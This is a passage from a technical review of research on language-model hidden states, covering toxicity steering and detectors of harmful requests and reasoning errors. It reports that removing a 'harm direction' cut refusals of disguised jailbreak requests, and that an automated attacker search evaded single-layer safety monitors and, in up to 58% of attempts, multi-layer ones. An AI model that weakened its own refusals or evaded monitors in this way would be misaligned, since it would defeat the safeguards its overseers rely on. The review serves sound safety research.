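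1. Have a model continue 2,000 toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts.
2. Score each continuation with a toxicity classifier, then remove its tokens one at a time. A token counts as toxic if removing it lowers the score enough.
3. For each toxic token, calculate how changing the final hidden state would most quickly raise the token's probability. This is the gradient of its log-probability.
4. Find the few directions that account for most of these gradients. Together they form the "toxicity subspace".

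While the model generates new text, they remove part of each final hidden state h:

new h = h − βPh

Here Ph is the part of h that lies in the subspace, and β sets how much of it to remove. If the subspace were the first of two axes, removing all of Ph would change h from (3, 4) to (0, 4). The intervention reduced the toxicity of Mistral-7B's output by 38% and that of a fine-tuned version by 34%.

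This does show that the subspace affects the output, but the effect is nearly guaranteed by the way they constructed it. The model scores each possible next token v by multiplying h by that token's output vector, w(v). Leaving aside the final rescaling, the gradient for a toxic token t is:

w(t) − Σ p(v) w(v)

This is the toxic token's output vector minus the probability-weighted average of all output vectors. The subspace therefore consists largely of the output vectors of toxic words, and removing it makes those words less likely. This is more like softly banning certain words than removing hostile intent.

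The measurement has the same bias toward wording over intent. Singh and colleagues scored the output with Detoxify, an open classifier trained on Jigsaw's data. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Detoxify's documentation warns that it treats profanity as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent. A model that expressed the same hostility more politely would therefore appear to have improved.

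### Where toxicity shows and where it can be changed

In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) searched for toxicity throughout the model using lenses, small trained maps that translate the numbers inside a network into words. A layer's attention step has many parallel units called heads. For 200 toxic prompts, the researchers translated each head's output into its 50 most likely words and counted how many were on a list of toxic words.

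In LLaMA-3-8B, five heads accounted for about 35% of the toxic words. The same head ranked first with all three kinds of trained lens, in all three training runs of each. Switching off the 15 highest-ranked heads reduced the toxicity of the model's output by 16.7%, while switching off 15 random heads raised it by about 5%.

The evidence that the heads cause toxic output depends on which lens chose them. Switching off the top 15 heads from the other two trained lenses changed toxicity by less than 1%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the 16.7% may be partly luck. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the top five heads held only about 10% of the toxic words, and switching off the highest-ranked heads worked no better than switching off random ones.

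Pettyjohn and colleagues also subtracted a toxic direction, again derived from the output vectors of toxic words, at six kinds of location in each layer. In LLaMA-3-8B, subtracting it from the output of the feed-forward networks worked best, reducing toxicity by 34%, although the lenses had found the least toxicity there. The lenses found high toxicity in the inputs to the same networks, but subtracting the direction there made the model's output more toxic. Across the six kinds of location, the correlation between how visible toxicity was and how well the intervention reduced it was −0.43. With only six points, chance could easily produce that correlation, so it isn't evidence of a general inverse relationship. The individual cases show that the place where toxicity is easiest to detect need not be the best place to change it. The best place also differed between models, and the most effective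 location in GPT-2 had almost no effect in LLaMA-3-8B.

The feed-forward result is relevant to TaT because a displacement is the sum of a layer's attention output and its feed-forward output. Feed-forward outputs can evidently change how many toxic words a model writes. But TaT classifies text that the model reads, and Damirchi and colleagues ran no interventions. To test whether the model uses the signal that TaT detects, one could find the displacements that most affect TaT's score, remove them while the model reads a hostile statement, and check whether the model still recognises it as hostile.

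## Harmful requests: does the path add anything to position?

Some harmful requests, called jailbreaks, are disguised, for example as fiction or role play, to get past a model's safeguards. Researchers disagree about whether the path of a model's hidden states across layers helps to detect harmful requests. Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026) argue that the shape of the path reveals harmful intent that a single layer can miss. But in *Geometry-Lite*, Sim and Park (2026) found that position accounts for nearly all of the detection performance. The evidence mostly supports Sim and Park. Using several layers helps, but how the hidden states move between them seems to add very little.

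Both pairs reduce the last token's hidden state at each layer to a layer score, which measures how far the state lies on the harmful or harmless side of a boundary. "Position", or level, means the scores themselves, and "motion" means how they change from one layer to the next.

### Eight safety benchmarks

Mohammad and Bayazıt trained their detector on WildGuardMix, a mixture of plain and disguised prompts released with *WildGuard* (2024), and tested it on eight benchmarks. Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes*, used the same eight for a different detector and counted the prompts in each. The last column below is the F1 of a detector that simply flags everything:

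| Benchmark | Contents | Harmful | Harmless | F1 from flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | Conversations with a chatbot | 233 | 126 | 78.7 |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests | 239 | 0 | 100 |
| OpenAI Moderation | Prompts in eight risk categories | 522 | 1,158 | 47.4 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | Requests in five areas of harm | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| ToxicChat | Real queries to a chatbot | 362 | 2,491 | 22.5 |
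| WildGuardMix | Plain and disguised prompts | 754 | 945 | 61.5 |
| WildJailbreak | Disguised prompts only | 2,000 | 210 | 95.0 |
| XSTest | Harmful prompts and harmless lookalikes | 197 | 249 | 61.3 |

Flagging every request as harmful gives an average score of 70.8, so an average in the high 80s is less impressive than it sounds. On WildJailbreak, the benchmark that matters most for the argument about disguised requests, flagging everything scores only five points below perfect.

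On HarmBench, Mohammad and Bayazıt probably report F1 for the harmful class, as the table above does. They describe their scores as macro-averaged F1, the mean of the F1 scores for the harmful and harmless classes. But HarmBench has no harmless requests, so any imperfect detector would have a macro-averaged F1 below 50, and their scores there are 97 to 99.

### HERALD

Mohammad and Bayazıt call their detector HERALD. It begins by finding a "harm direction" at each layer with linear discriminant analysis (LDA):

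v(l) ∝ S(l)⁻¹ (μ_harmful(l) − μ_harmless(l))

The two μ's are the average hidden states of harmful and harmless training prompts at layer l. S(l) is the within-class covariance matrix, which describes how hidden states vary among prompts with the same label. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to directions in which prompts with the same label differ a lot, for instance because of length or phrasing. This raised average F1 by 0.5 to 0.8 points over a plain difference of means.

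With thousands of dimensions and limited data, S(l) is too unreliable to invert directly. HERALD therefore mixes it with a matrix that weights all directions equally, a technique called shrinkage. Without shrinkage, average F1 on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 86.3 to 61.3.

The layer score p(l) is the cosine of the angle between the hidden state and v(l). HERALD then summarises the scores from all the layers in seven features. Suppose a four-layer model gave a prompt the scores 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4:

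| Feature | Definition | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Final score | Score at the last layer | 0.4 |
| Mean | Average over layers | 0.2 |
| Total rise | Last score minus first | 0.4 |
| Curvature | Average absolute change in the step size | 0.1 |
| Monotonicity | Share of steps that go up | 1 |
| Onset layer | First layer above a threshold, here 0.25 | 3 |
| Onset score | Score at that layer | 0.3 |

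The real threshold is the 90th percentile of scores in the training data. The total rise is what the paper also calls the slope.

A neural network with 288 parameters turns the seven features into a verdict. The advertised figure of 288 leaves out the harm directions, which contain another 131,072 learned numbers for Llama. Even with these included, HERALD takes up only 262 kilobytes.

### HERALD against guard models

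A guard model is a separate language model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. Mohammad and Bayazıt report an average F1 of 89.3 for HERALD on OLMo2-7B and 86.3 on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 87.8 for the best of four guards. But the eight scores they list for that guard average 90.3, which is higher than the average for any version of HERALD. The averages for the other three guards are correct.

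The guards' names also look wrong, and Mohammad and Bayazıt may well have mixed them up. In an appendix, they identify the best guard as Meta's Llama Guard 3, but Chrabąszcz and colleagues measured Llama Guard 3 at 79.6 on the same benchmarks. Chrabąszcz and colleagues' eight scores for it are all within two points of those that Mohammad and Bayazıt give for the guard they call Aegis. The scores Mohammad and Bayazıt give for Llama Guard 3 are close to WildGuard's on six of the eight benchmarks.

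In their results, HERALD beat every guard on WildJailbreak only with OLMo2, although they also write that it did so with all four language models. It scored 98.4 with OLMo2, against 96.9 for the best guard, but 95.8 with Llama, 94.3 with Mistral and 92.1 with Qwen3. If they used the test set that Chrabąszcz and colleagues describe, flagging every prompt would score higher than HERALD did with Mistral or Qwen3.

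WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak draw on a common source, so HERALD may also have benefited from familiar wording. To check this, Mohammad and Bayazıt selected the 412 WildJailbreak prompts that least resembled the training data. On these, HERALD with OLMo2 scored 95.7 and the best guard scored 94.8, a lead of 0.9 points rather than the 2.5 to 3 they claim. With Llama, HERALD scored 93.1 and trailed both guards they tested.

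### Does harm build up through the layers?

Mohammad and Bayazıt found that harmful prompts' scores started near zero, rose steadily from about layer 8 and ended high, while harmless prompts' scores stayed flat or wobbled. They think HERALD is especially well suited to disguised requests, because the intent of these requests is hidden at first and emerges gradually.

This explanation mixes up the path across tokens with the path across layers. The purpose of a request may become clear gradually from token to token, but HERALD uses only the last token, which can draw on the whole request from the first layer onwards. A purpose that becomes clear late in the text may therefore still emerge in an early layer.

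In their measurements with Llama, disguised requests crossed the onset threshold at layer 7.4 on average, and direct harmful requests at layer 14.2. This also counts against the idea that the score rises as the model represents intent more clearly, because direct requests should then cross first. The early crossing is easier to explain if the harm direction partly responds to the style of a disguise, such as an elaborate fictional frame, which can be detected in earlier layers than the request's purpose.

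The paper backs the pattern with a proposition, but the proposition assumes what it concludes. One of its premises is that harmful prompts' scores rise with depth on average, and its conclusion is that they rise with depth on average. A more formal version in the appendix assumes instead that the following ratio never falls from one layer to the next:

(gap between the classes' average scores)² / variance within classes

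This doesn't imply a rise either, because the ratio can grow while both averages stay the same. For example, if the gap stays at 1 and the variance shrinks from 1 to 0.25, the ratio grows from 1 to 4.

An intervention provides better evidence that the harm directions affect the model's behavior. Mohammad and Bayazıt took 200 disguised requests that the models would normally refuse and removed the harm direction from the hidden state at the layer where the score rose fastest, usually between layers 14 and 18. Llama's refusals fell from 94.5% to 61.0%, and OLMo2's from 93.0% to 58.5%. Removing the direction at layer 4 or layer 30 lowered refusals by only 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points. They don't report a control that removes a random direction at the same layer. Still, the result suggests that the hidden state's position along the harm direction affects whether the model refuses, though the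 experiment doesn't test whether the path to that position matters.

### Stacking the scores

The obvious alternative to HERALD's seven features is score stacking, which feeds every layer's score to a simple classifier that learns a weight for each layer. Chrabąszcz and colleagues' detector, the Multi-Layer Prototype Moderator (MLPM), works this way. At each layer, it measures the Mahalanobis distance from the prompt's hidden state to the average hidden state for harmful prompts and to the average for harmless ones, then converts the two distances to a probability of harm. It combines the layers in a weighted sum, with a penalty that pushes many of the weights to zero.

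Both distances use the same covariance matrix, so the points equally far from the two averages form a flat boundary perpendicular to Σ⁻¹(μ_harmful − μ_harmless). That is HERALD's formula for the harm direction. The two detectors therefore draw nearly the same kind of boundary at each layer and differ mainly in how they combine the results. Their developers also used the same training data and four language models:

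| Model | HERALD, average F1 | MLPM, average F1 | HERALD, WildJailbreak | MLPM, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 89.3 | 90.2 | 98.4 | 97.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.3 | 88.3 | 95.8 | 94.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 86.3 | 87.6 | 94.3 | 93.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.7 | 86.0 | 92.1 | 92.0 |

MLPM has the higher average for every model, without any feature for slope, onset or curvature. HERALD is slightly ahead on WildJailbreak with every model, as Mohammad and Bayazıt would predict. But the lead is at most 1.1 points, and the scores come from separate papers, so small differences in setup could explain it.

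The comparison is less clear because MLPM may not be a pure test of position. Chrabąszcz and colleagues write that they use the "outputs" of the feed-forward networks, which could mean the hidden states after the feed-forward step or only what that step adds to them. If they mean the second, MLPM uses part of each displacement.

Mohammad and Bayazıt's own stacking baseline, a small network that received all the layer scores, scored 0.9 to 1.3 points lower than HERALD. They write that it was the same 288-parameter network that HERALD uses. With 32 scores as input instead of seven features, that network would need about 1,100 parameters, so either the count is wrong or they shrank the network to about eight hidden units. A smaller network could explain the gap.

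Stacking layers does improve on using a single layer. MLPM beat a version of itself restricted to the last layer by 0.6 to 3.4 points, depending on the model. HERALD beat its own last-layer score by 1.3 to 1.9 points, which is within that range. Chrabąszcz and colleagues found that a few well-chosen layers worked better than all of them. The useful layers were in the middle for Mistral and near the end for OLMo2.

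### Geometry-Lite

Sim and Park designed their detector, Geometry-Lite, to separate the contributions of level and motion. It computes three kinds of layer score, all positive on the harmless side:

- **Class averages:** the distance to the average harmful prompt minus the distance to the average harmless one.
- **Neighbours:** the average cosine distance to the eight nearest harmful training prompts minus the same for the eight nearest harmless ones.
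- **Linear boundary:** the score from a logistic regression, as in an ordinary linear probe.

Each kind of score gives one number per layer, and Geometry-Lite summarises that sequence with 13 features in three groups. Take a four-layer sequence of 2, −1, −3, −2:

| Group | Features | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Level | 7 | Final score (−2), lowest score (−3), share of layers below zero (3/4) |
| Change | 2 | Total movement towards the harmful side (3 + 2 = 5), and the same for the last third of layers |
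| Shape | 4 | First layer below zero (2), total distance moved (3 + 2 + 1 = 6) |

A logistic regression on all 39 features classifies prompts as harmful or harmless. Sim and Park compared it with several alternatives on nine models with 1.2 to 70 billion parameters, using seven benchmarks, including WildJailbreak, XSTest and ToxicChat. They trained on 70% of the prompts and tested on the other 30%, keeping variants of the same prompt on the same side of the split.

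One alternative was a cut-down version of TaT, the LSTM trained on displacements, which received only the last token's displacements. The other multi-layer baselines stacked either linear-boundary scores or scores along the difference of means. In the table, "caught" means the share of harmful prompts flagged when the threshold allows the stated false-positive rate:

| Detector | AUROC | Caught at 1% false positives | Caught at 3% | Caught at 5% |
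|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single layer | 0.941 | 34.1% | 56.4% | 68.6% |
| Stacking, difference of means | 0.911 | 28.0% | 46.6% | 57.4% |
| TaT, last token | 0.945 | 35.8% | 56.7% | 69.4% |
| Stacking, linear boundaries | 0.954 | 38.5% | 64.1% | 74.7% |
| Geometry-Lite | 0.955 | 40.9% | 64.3% | 75.0% |

Geometry-Lite and linear stacking are practically tied. Both are a little better than the TaT version, which barely improves on a single layer.

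### Low false-positive rates

The AUROCs make the detectors look more similar and more useful than they are. Geometry-Lite's AUROC is only 0.014 higher than the best single layer's, but at a 5% false-positive rate it detects 6.4 percentage points more of the harmful prompts.

Even the best detector misses most harmful prompts when false alarms have to be rare. Suppose a service gets a million requests, a thousand of them harmful. At a 1% false-positive rate, Geometry-Lite would catch about 409 of the harmful requests and raise nearly 10,000 false alarms, or about 24 for each one caught.

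Sim and Park also report results on ToxicChat, BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF, the three benchmarks they had singled out as hard before comparing methods. These contain real users' queries or human safety judgements. At a 1% false-positive rate, all five detectors caught between 19% and 21% of the harmful prompts, so the extra layers made almost no difference. At a 5% rate, Geometry-Lite caught 48.4% and the best single layer caught 43.5%.

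HERALD's false-positive rate is low by comparison, averaging under 1.5% on seven sets of harmless prompts, but several of those sets contain only code, school mathematics or exam questions, which are easy to tell from harmful requests. On Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions to a chatbot, HERALD flagged 3% to 6% of prompts.

### Level against change

Sim and Park retrained Geometry-Lite on each group of features separately. They ran the same comparison on benchmarks left out of training:

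| Features | AUROC, familiar benchmarks | AUROC, left-out benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 0.851 | 0.776 |
| Change only | 0.900 | 0.795 |
| Level only | 0.954 | 0.898 |
| Level and change | 0.955 | 0.898 |
| All | 0.955 | 0.898 |

The change features contain information, since 0.900 is far above chance, but they add almost nothing once the level is known. This makes sense because a prompt whose scores move far towards the harmful side will usually end up there.

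Adding change and shape to level also made little difference to individual predictions, correcting 108 errors and introducing 62 new ones across 23,481 predictions. Sim and Park conclude that the signal lies in how persistently a prompt stays on one side of the boundary, and that motion only occasionally corrects a prediction. Adding change to level helped slightly on the hard benchmarks when those were left out of training. The share of harmful prompts caught rose from 20.9% to 21.6% at a 3% false-positive rate, and from 29.8% to 30.4% at 5%.

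The grouping slightly favours level, because level has 21 features and change has six. The level group also includes the average change from the first layer to the last, which most people would call motion. Repeating the test without that feature would show whether it matters.

A deeper limitation is that a change in a layer score is not the same as a displacement. For a linear boundary, the score is s(l) = w(l)·h(l) + b(l), and Sim and Park fit new weights at every layer. If d(l) is the displacement, the change in score is:

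s(l+1) − s(l) = w(l+1)·d(l) + [w(l+1) − w(l)]·h(l) + b(l+1) − b(l)

Only the first term depends on what the layer added. The rest comes from switching to a different boundary, and would be there even if the layer added nothing. The change features therefore mix changes in the hidden state with differences between separately fitted probes. Their weakness is good evidence against using changes in layer scores, but weaker evidence against using displacements. HERALD's steadily rising scores have the same problem, because each layer has its own harm direction.

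### What HERALD's features measure

HERALD mostly measures level, as Sim and Park define it. Its final score, mean and onset score are positions, and Sim and Park would also count its total rise as level. Its onset layer, curvature and monotonicity are shape features. None of its features exactly matches their change group, although monotonicity comes close.

Mohammad and Bayazıt's ablation fits this reading. On OLMo2, the final score alone reached an average F1 of 87.8. Adding the mean and the total rise increased it to 88.5. Then adding monotonicity and curvature, the two features that depend on individual steps between layers, increased it to 89.1, and the onset features increased it to 89.3. The two step-based features added 0.6 points on both OLMo2 and Llama, and 0.9 on Mistral. These gains are small given Mohammad and Bayazıt's main claim that the shape of the path is more informative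 than any snapshot.

The paper calls the onset layer the most valuable addition, because removing it from the full detector lowered the average on OLMo2 from 89.3 to 88.4. But the version just before the onset layer was added scored 89.1, even though the 88.4 version had all the same features. The two scores can't both be right unless scores vary between runs by much more than the 0.3 points the paper allows for. The onset layer could therefore add 0.2 points or 0.9.

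HERALD's lead over the best single layer is also smaller than it appears in one of the paper's tables. The table shows a gap of 1.8 points on OLMo2, but HERALD's average covers eight benchmarks and the single layer's covers seven. On the same seven, the gap is 1.0 points.

### Benchmarks left out of training

The best case for displacements comes from Sim and Park's tests on unfamiliar data. They trained each detector on six benchmarks, tested it on the seventh, and repeated this for all seven. These are AUROCs averaged over the nine models:

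| Left-out benchmark | Best single layer | TaT, last token | Geometry-Lite | Stacking, linear boundaries | Stacking, difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 0.754 | 0.742 | 0.763 | 0.767 | 0.733 |
| DoNotAnswer | 0.880 | 0.968 | 0.974 | 0.933 | 0.868 |
| JBB-Behaviors | 0.832 | 0.879 | 0.862 | 0.871 | 0.937 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.870 | 0.902 | 0.903 | 0.900 | 0.906 |
| ToxicChat | 0.751 | 0.818 | 0.798 | 0.799 | 0.877 |
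| WildJailbreak | 0.835 | 0.984 | 0.990 | 0.965 | 0.920 |
| XSTest | 0.975 | 0.988 | 0.996 | 0.990 | 0.979 |
| Mean | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.898 | 0.889 | 0.889 |

Here the TaT version ties with Geometry-Lite and beats linear stacking on five of the seven benchmarks. It also scores 0.055 higher than the best single layer, compared with 0.004 higher on familiar benchmarks. Sim and Park say little about this result, although it is the most favourable to TaT.

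But it doesn't show that motion is what transfers. Geometry-Lite's level features did just as well on their own, and an LSTM can recover much of the position by adding up displacements. The missing control is the same LSTM trained on the last token's hidden states. When Damirchi and colleagues compared displacements with hidden states on reasoning benchmarks, using all tokens, neither input was consistently better.

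The way the detector drew its boundaries mattered more than whether it used motion. Stacking along the difference of means was the worst method on familiar data, but it beat every other method by at least 0.058 on ToxicChat and JBB-Behaviors. To explain this, Sim and Park measured the gap between the scores of harmful and harmless prompts, relative to the spread within each class. On the training benchmarks, the linear boundary from logistic regression separated the two classes about 2.6 times as well as the class averages did, but it kept only 43% of that separation on the left-out benchmark, while the class averages lost none on average. Logistic regression apparently fits peculiarities of the training benchmarks that mostly don't affect a plain average.

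On the three hard benchmarks, the simplest version of Geometry-Lite, which uses only the class-average scores, did best. With those benchmarks held out, its AUROC was 0.837, compared with 0.821 for the full detector. At a 5% false positive rate, it caught 37.5% of harmful prompts, while the full detector caught 29.1%.

### Joining hidden states from several layers

*Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* (Liu, He and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) presents a final detector, Sentinel, that does not use layer scores. Liu and colleagues train a probe on each layer, keep the layers with accurate probes, and discard those whose probes respond to various disguises in nearly the same way, which leaves five to eight layers. Sentinel joins the hidden states of these layers into one long vector and classifies it with a small neural network. It computes no changes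 between layers, so it is another detector of position, although Liu and colleagues describe it as tracking how signals evolve.

Its training data is a serious weakness. The 1,000 harmful examples are sexual descriptions derived from web images, and the 1,000 harmless ones are sentences that an OpenAI model wrote about the warmth and comfort of home life. A classifier could separate these by topic or by whether a machine wrote them. *False Sense of Security*, a 2025 study of similar probes, reports that accuracy fell from over 99% to between 18% and 37% on cleaned versions of harmful prompts, because the probes had learned trigger words and the phrasing of instructions.

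Sentinel averaged 90% to 94% accuracy over four benchmarks, compared with 58% for Llama Guard 3. Three of the four consist of prompts for image generators, many of them sexual, which suits Sentinel's training. The fourth, Labelled, mixes tweets with other harmful and neutral text. Sentinel's accuracy on it was about 84%, but the precision and recall that Liu and colleagues report imply that about 84% of the texts are harmful, so flagging every text would have done as well. Sentinel nearly did that, flagging 91% to almost 100% of the harmless texts, depending on the language model. With the threshold raised to allow only 1% false positives, it caught 5% to 26% of the harmful texts.

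Sentinel's most useful result is that monitoring several layers makes the detector harder to evade. Liu and colleagues simulated an attacker who knows everything about the detector and searches automatically for text that makes a harmful prompt look harmless. The search always beat a single-layer version, after 13 steps on average, but it beat the full version at most 58% of the time in up to 500 steps, because changes that lowered the score at one layer often raised it at another. This is a good reason to monitor several layers even if motion between them adds nothing to accuracy, though a detector that fails against more than half of such attacks still needs other safeguards.

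## Errors in reasoning that the model writes itself

Most of the detectors of valid reasoning described so far judge a supplied answer. Reasoning models write their own working, called a chain of thought, which can run to thousands of tokens before the answer. Detecting mistakes in that working would be more useful than picking the right answer from four options, but it is harder to test fairly. Models fail more often on hard problems and in long chains, so a detector can score well by measuring difficulty or length without detecting any mistakes.

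### What changes with a self-written chain

In a multiple-choice test, question difficulty has little effect on how a detector ranks the candidates, because they all answer the same question. The reasoning chains that a model writes itself answer different questions, so a detector can rank right answers above wrong ones just by identifying which questions are hard.

The path also becomes much longer. A 10,000-token chain in Llama 3.1 8B has 320,000 displacements, far more than TaT's LSTM processes for a multiple-choice answer. Most researchers therefore pick one layer, or average over several, and follow the hidden state's path across tokens.

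Most studies label a whole chain of reasoning by its final answer, so a chain that goes wrong in its last line counts as wrong from its first token. Labels for individual steps, like those in ProcessBench, avoid this problem but are expensive. Another option is to restart the model several times from a point partway through the chain and count how often it still reaches the right answer.

### Movement between segments

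Vilas, Yousefi and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Traces*, cut each chain into segments of 500 tokens and averaged the hidden states within each segment, separately for every layer. They then calculated three measures that need no training. Suppose a chain has three segments, and their averages at one layer are (0, 0), (3, 0) and (3, 4):

| Measure | Definition at one layer | Value here |
|---|---|---|
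| Net Change | Distance from first segment to last, divided by the number of segments | 5/3 = 1.67 |
| Cumulative Change | Sum of the distances between successive segments | 3 + 4 = 7 |
| Aligned Change | Average cosine between each step and the overall direction from first to last | (0.6 + 0.8)/2 = 0.7 |

The three final scores are averages over all the layers. They measure change across tokens and do not depend on how the hidden state differs from one layer to the next.

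Three open reasoning models wrote five chains for each problem in GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions), AIME 2025 (30 competition mathematics problems) and a set of 180 route-planning problems. In chains with correct answers, the hidden states ended further from where they started (Net Change, average AUROC 0.71), covered less total distance (Cumulative Change, 0.74) and moved more directly (Aligned Change, 0.73). Two cross-layer measures in the style of Chain-of-Embedding averaged 0.58 and 0.67, and three measures of the model's confidence in its answer averaged 0.44 to 0.59.

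However, all three measures depend on chain length. Net Change divides by the number of segments, so it tends to be lower in long chains, while Cumulative Change adds up more steps and tends to be higher. Aligned Change is 1 for any chain of two segments, because the only step points in the overall direction, and it falls as further steps point in other directions. If wrong answers come from longer chains, each measure would separate right from wrong in the direction that Vilas and colleagues observed, even if the size and direction of each step were unrelated to errors. Their AUROC comparison does not include chain length as a baseline.

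They did test length in another way, by choosing the shortest of the five chains for each problem. On average, this was 1.4 points less accurate than a majority vote among the five. But the five chains all attempt the same problem, so this test removes differences in difficulty between problems. Length is a much stronger cue in the AUROCs because they pool chains from all the problems.

Vilas and colleagues also used their measures to reduce computation. The model writes up to five chains, one at a time, and the first to pass a threshold supplies the answer. If none passes, they take the majority answer. Compared with always taking a majority vote among five chains, this used 48% fewer tokens and raised accuracy by 2.6 points on average. The largest gain was 14 points, for Qwen3-14B on AIME. However, a single AIME problem counts for 3.3 points, and choosing the shortest chain gained 10. The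 comparison also leaves out always accepting the first chain, which would use the fewest tokens, about 80% fewer than the majority vote.

### Change across tokens against change across layers

Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, combined both kinds of change in one score. For token t and layer l, they calculate:

T(t,l) = ‖h(t,l) − h(t−1,l)‖

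D(t,l) = ‖h(t,l) − h(t,l−1)‖

T is the change since the previous token at the same layer. D is the change since the previous layer for the same token, so it is the length of a displacement. Their score, StALT, averages T over the layers with weights that depend on D, then averages the result over the chain:

w(t,l) = e^D(t,l) / (sum of e^D(t,k) over all layers k)

StALT = average over tokens of [sum over layers of w(t,l) × T(t,l)]

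Because of the exponentials, a layer with a slightly longer displacement than the others gets most of the weight. If three layers have displacements of length 5, 8 and 6, their weights are 0.04, 0.84 and 0.11. With T values of 10, 40 and 10, this token contributes 35.3, whereas a plain average would give 20. StALT measures change across tokens and uses change across layers only to weight the layers.

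Furuya and Tanimura also tested the plain averages of T and D, which makes their study the most direct comparison of the two paths. These are AUROCs averaged over five reasoning models with 1.7 to 20 billion parameters:

| Score | MATH-500 | GSM8K | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens (fewer means correct) | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| StALT | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Plain change across tokens | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
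| Plain change across layers | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Chain-of-Embedding (CoE-R) | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.47 |

MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition mathematics problems. On average, change across tokens did clearly better than change across layers on both mathematics benchmarks, and weighting change across tokens by displacement helped on all three benchmarks. But counting tokens did at least as well as StALT on average. On GPQA, StALT was slightly ahead of the token count for all three Qwen3 models but far behind it for gpt-oss-20b (0.60 against 0.77).

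StALT predicted which of Qwen3-4B's answers were correct even within groups of MATH-500 reasoning chains of similar length, so it captures more than length. Furuya and Tanimura show this for only one model. Testing StALT and the token count together would show how much StALT improves on predictions from the token count alone.

Their results also help interpret those of Vilas and colleagues. Correct chains have a higher StALT, which averages over tokens, but a lower Cumulative Change, which adds up segments. They may therefore cover less total distance mainly because they are shorter, rather than because they move less at each step.

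Fine-tuning a model can also change its StALT. Furuya and Tanimura fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on worked solutions to a set of problems, then tested it on the same problems. Accuracy rose slightly while StALT fell steadily. They suggest the model was relying more on memorised patterns. A StALT threshold chosen for one version of a model may therefore not suit the next.

### Progress and stability

Jiang and colleagues, whose tests of Chain-of-Embedding were less favourable than the original ones, proposed a detector called TRACED that uses the final layer only. It follows the hidden state across tokens in four steps:

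1. Rescale the hidden states so that distances reflect changes in the model's output scores, as Manson did across layers.
2. Use labelled chains to find eight directions in which correct chains move most relative to incorrect ones, and discard the rest.
3. Measure "progress", the straight-line distance from the first token to the last divided by the number of tokens, and "stability", the average of Manson's curvature formula applied to successive tokens.
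4. Fit one bell-shaped distribution to these two numbers for correct chains and another for incorrect chains, then classify a new chain by which fits better.

Correct chains tended to have high progress and low curvature. Jiang and colleagues describe the opposite pattern as a "hesitation loop", in which the model keeps switching between exploring and reconsidering. TRACED's AUROC, averaged over six benchmarks, ranged from 0.70 to 0.79 across four models. That was about 0.03 higher than a linear probe's, and TRACED beat the probe in 22 of 24 comparisons.

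For DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, progress alone averaged 0.74 and curvature alone 0.71, both below the linear probe's 0.76. Together they reached 0.79. So the shape of the path seems to contain information that a single hidden state lacks, or at least that a linear probe doesn't extract.

The size of this advantage is uncertain because some of the tests appear to be very small. AUROC is the share of correct–incorrect pairs that a method ranks in the right order, and six of the seven baseline results for Qwen3-4B on MATH are exact multiples of 1/64. Eight correct and eight incorrect chains would produce this pattern, since they form 64 pairs. TRACED's own result is not a multiple of 1/64, so it may come from a different test set or an average of several runs.

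Jiang and colleagues found that the distance from start to end grew roughly with length to the power 0.82 in correct chains and 0.53 in incorrect ones. Progress is this distance divided by length, so it also falls in both groups as chains get longer. Making an incorrect chain four times as long would roughly halve its progress. When they checked chains with few, medium and many reasoning steps separately, DeepSeek's AUROC stayed between 0.75 and 0.78. Length is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result, though two chains with the same number of steps can have very different numbers of tokens.

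### Marked steps

In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026) told Llama 3.1 8B to begin its reasoning steps with "Step 1:", "Step 2:" and so on, and to put a marker before the final answer. They took the hidden state just before each marker, so the path has one point per step. It again runs across tokens, one layer at a time.

Linear probes could tell from the hidden state which step was about to begin, so the hidden state evidently reflects how far the solution has progressed. The probe for step 1 was over 99% accurate at every layer, while later steps became easy to identify only in deeper layers. The steps occupied separate regions of the hidden-state space before any training in reasoning, and probes trained on one version of Llama mostly worked on two others. The probes also worked fairly well (83% to 93% at the best layer) on solutions that the model wrote without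 instructions about format.

Correct and incorrect solutions became distinguishable only late in the solution. On GSM8K, the average distance between the states before steps 1 and 2 was 170.1 for correct solutions and 169.8 for incorrect ones. From the last step to the answer marker, the average distance was 115.0 for correct solutions and 101.6 for incorrect ones.

Sun and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict correctness from the final hidden state, before the answer marker, and the change since the last step. It reached an AUROC of 0.87 at its best layer and averaged 0.83 across layers. Features from the first two or three steps averaged 0.61 to 0.63. Including the change raised the average by only 0.02 over the final state alone, though they conclude that correctness depends on how the model reaches that state as well as on the state itself.

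The paper controls for length better than most. The number of steps alone gave an AUROC of 0.65, compared with 0.85 for the full detector over three training runs. Balancing the lengths of correct and incorrect solutions left the detector's score at 0.85.

The detector did much worse when transferred without retraining, scoring 0.73 on MATH-500 and 0.64 on MMLU. It scored 0.60 on GSM8K problems that the model solved without the prescribed format, even though the type of problem was the same. Much of what the detector learned must therefore be specific to the format.

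The paper's term "mid-reasoning" prediction also overstates how early the detector works, since it waits until the last step is complete. By then the model has usually worked out the answer to a GSM8K problem. Sun and colleagues still used the detector to decide when to make the model write another step. Among the solutions it flagged, this corrected 26 of 90 wrong answers and made 14 right ones wrong, a net gain of 0.9 points in accuracy over the whole test set. Adding a step to every solution lowered accuracy by 1.6 points.

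### Following a probe's score through the chain

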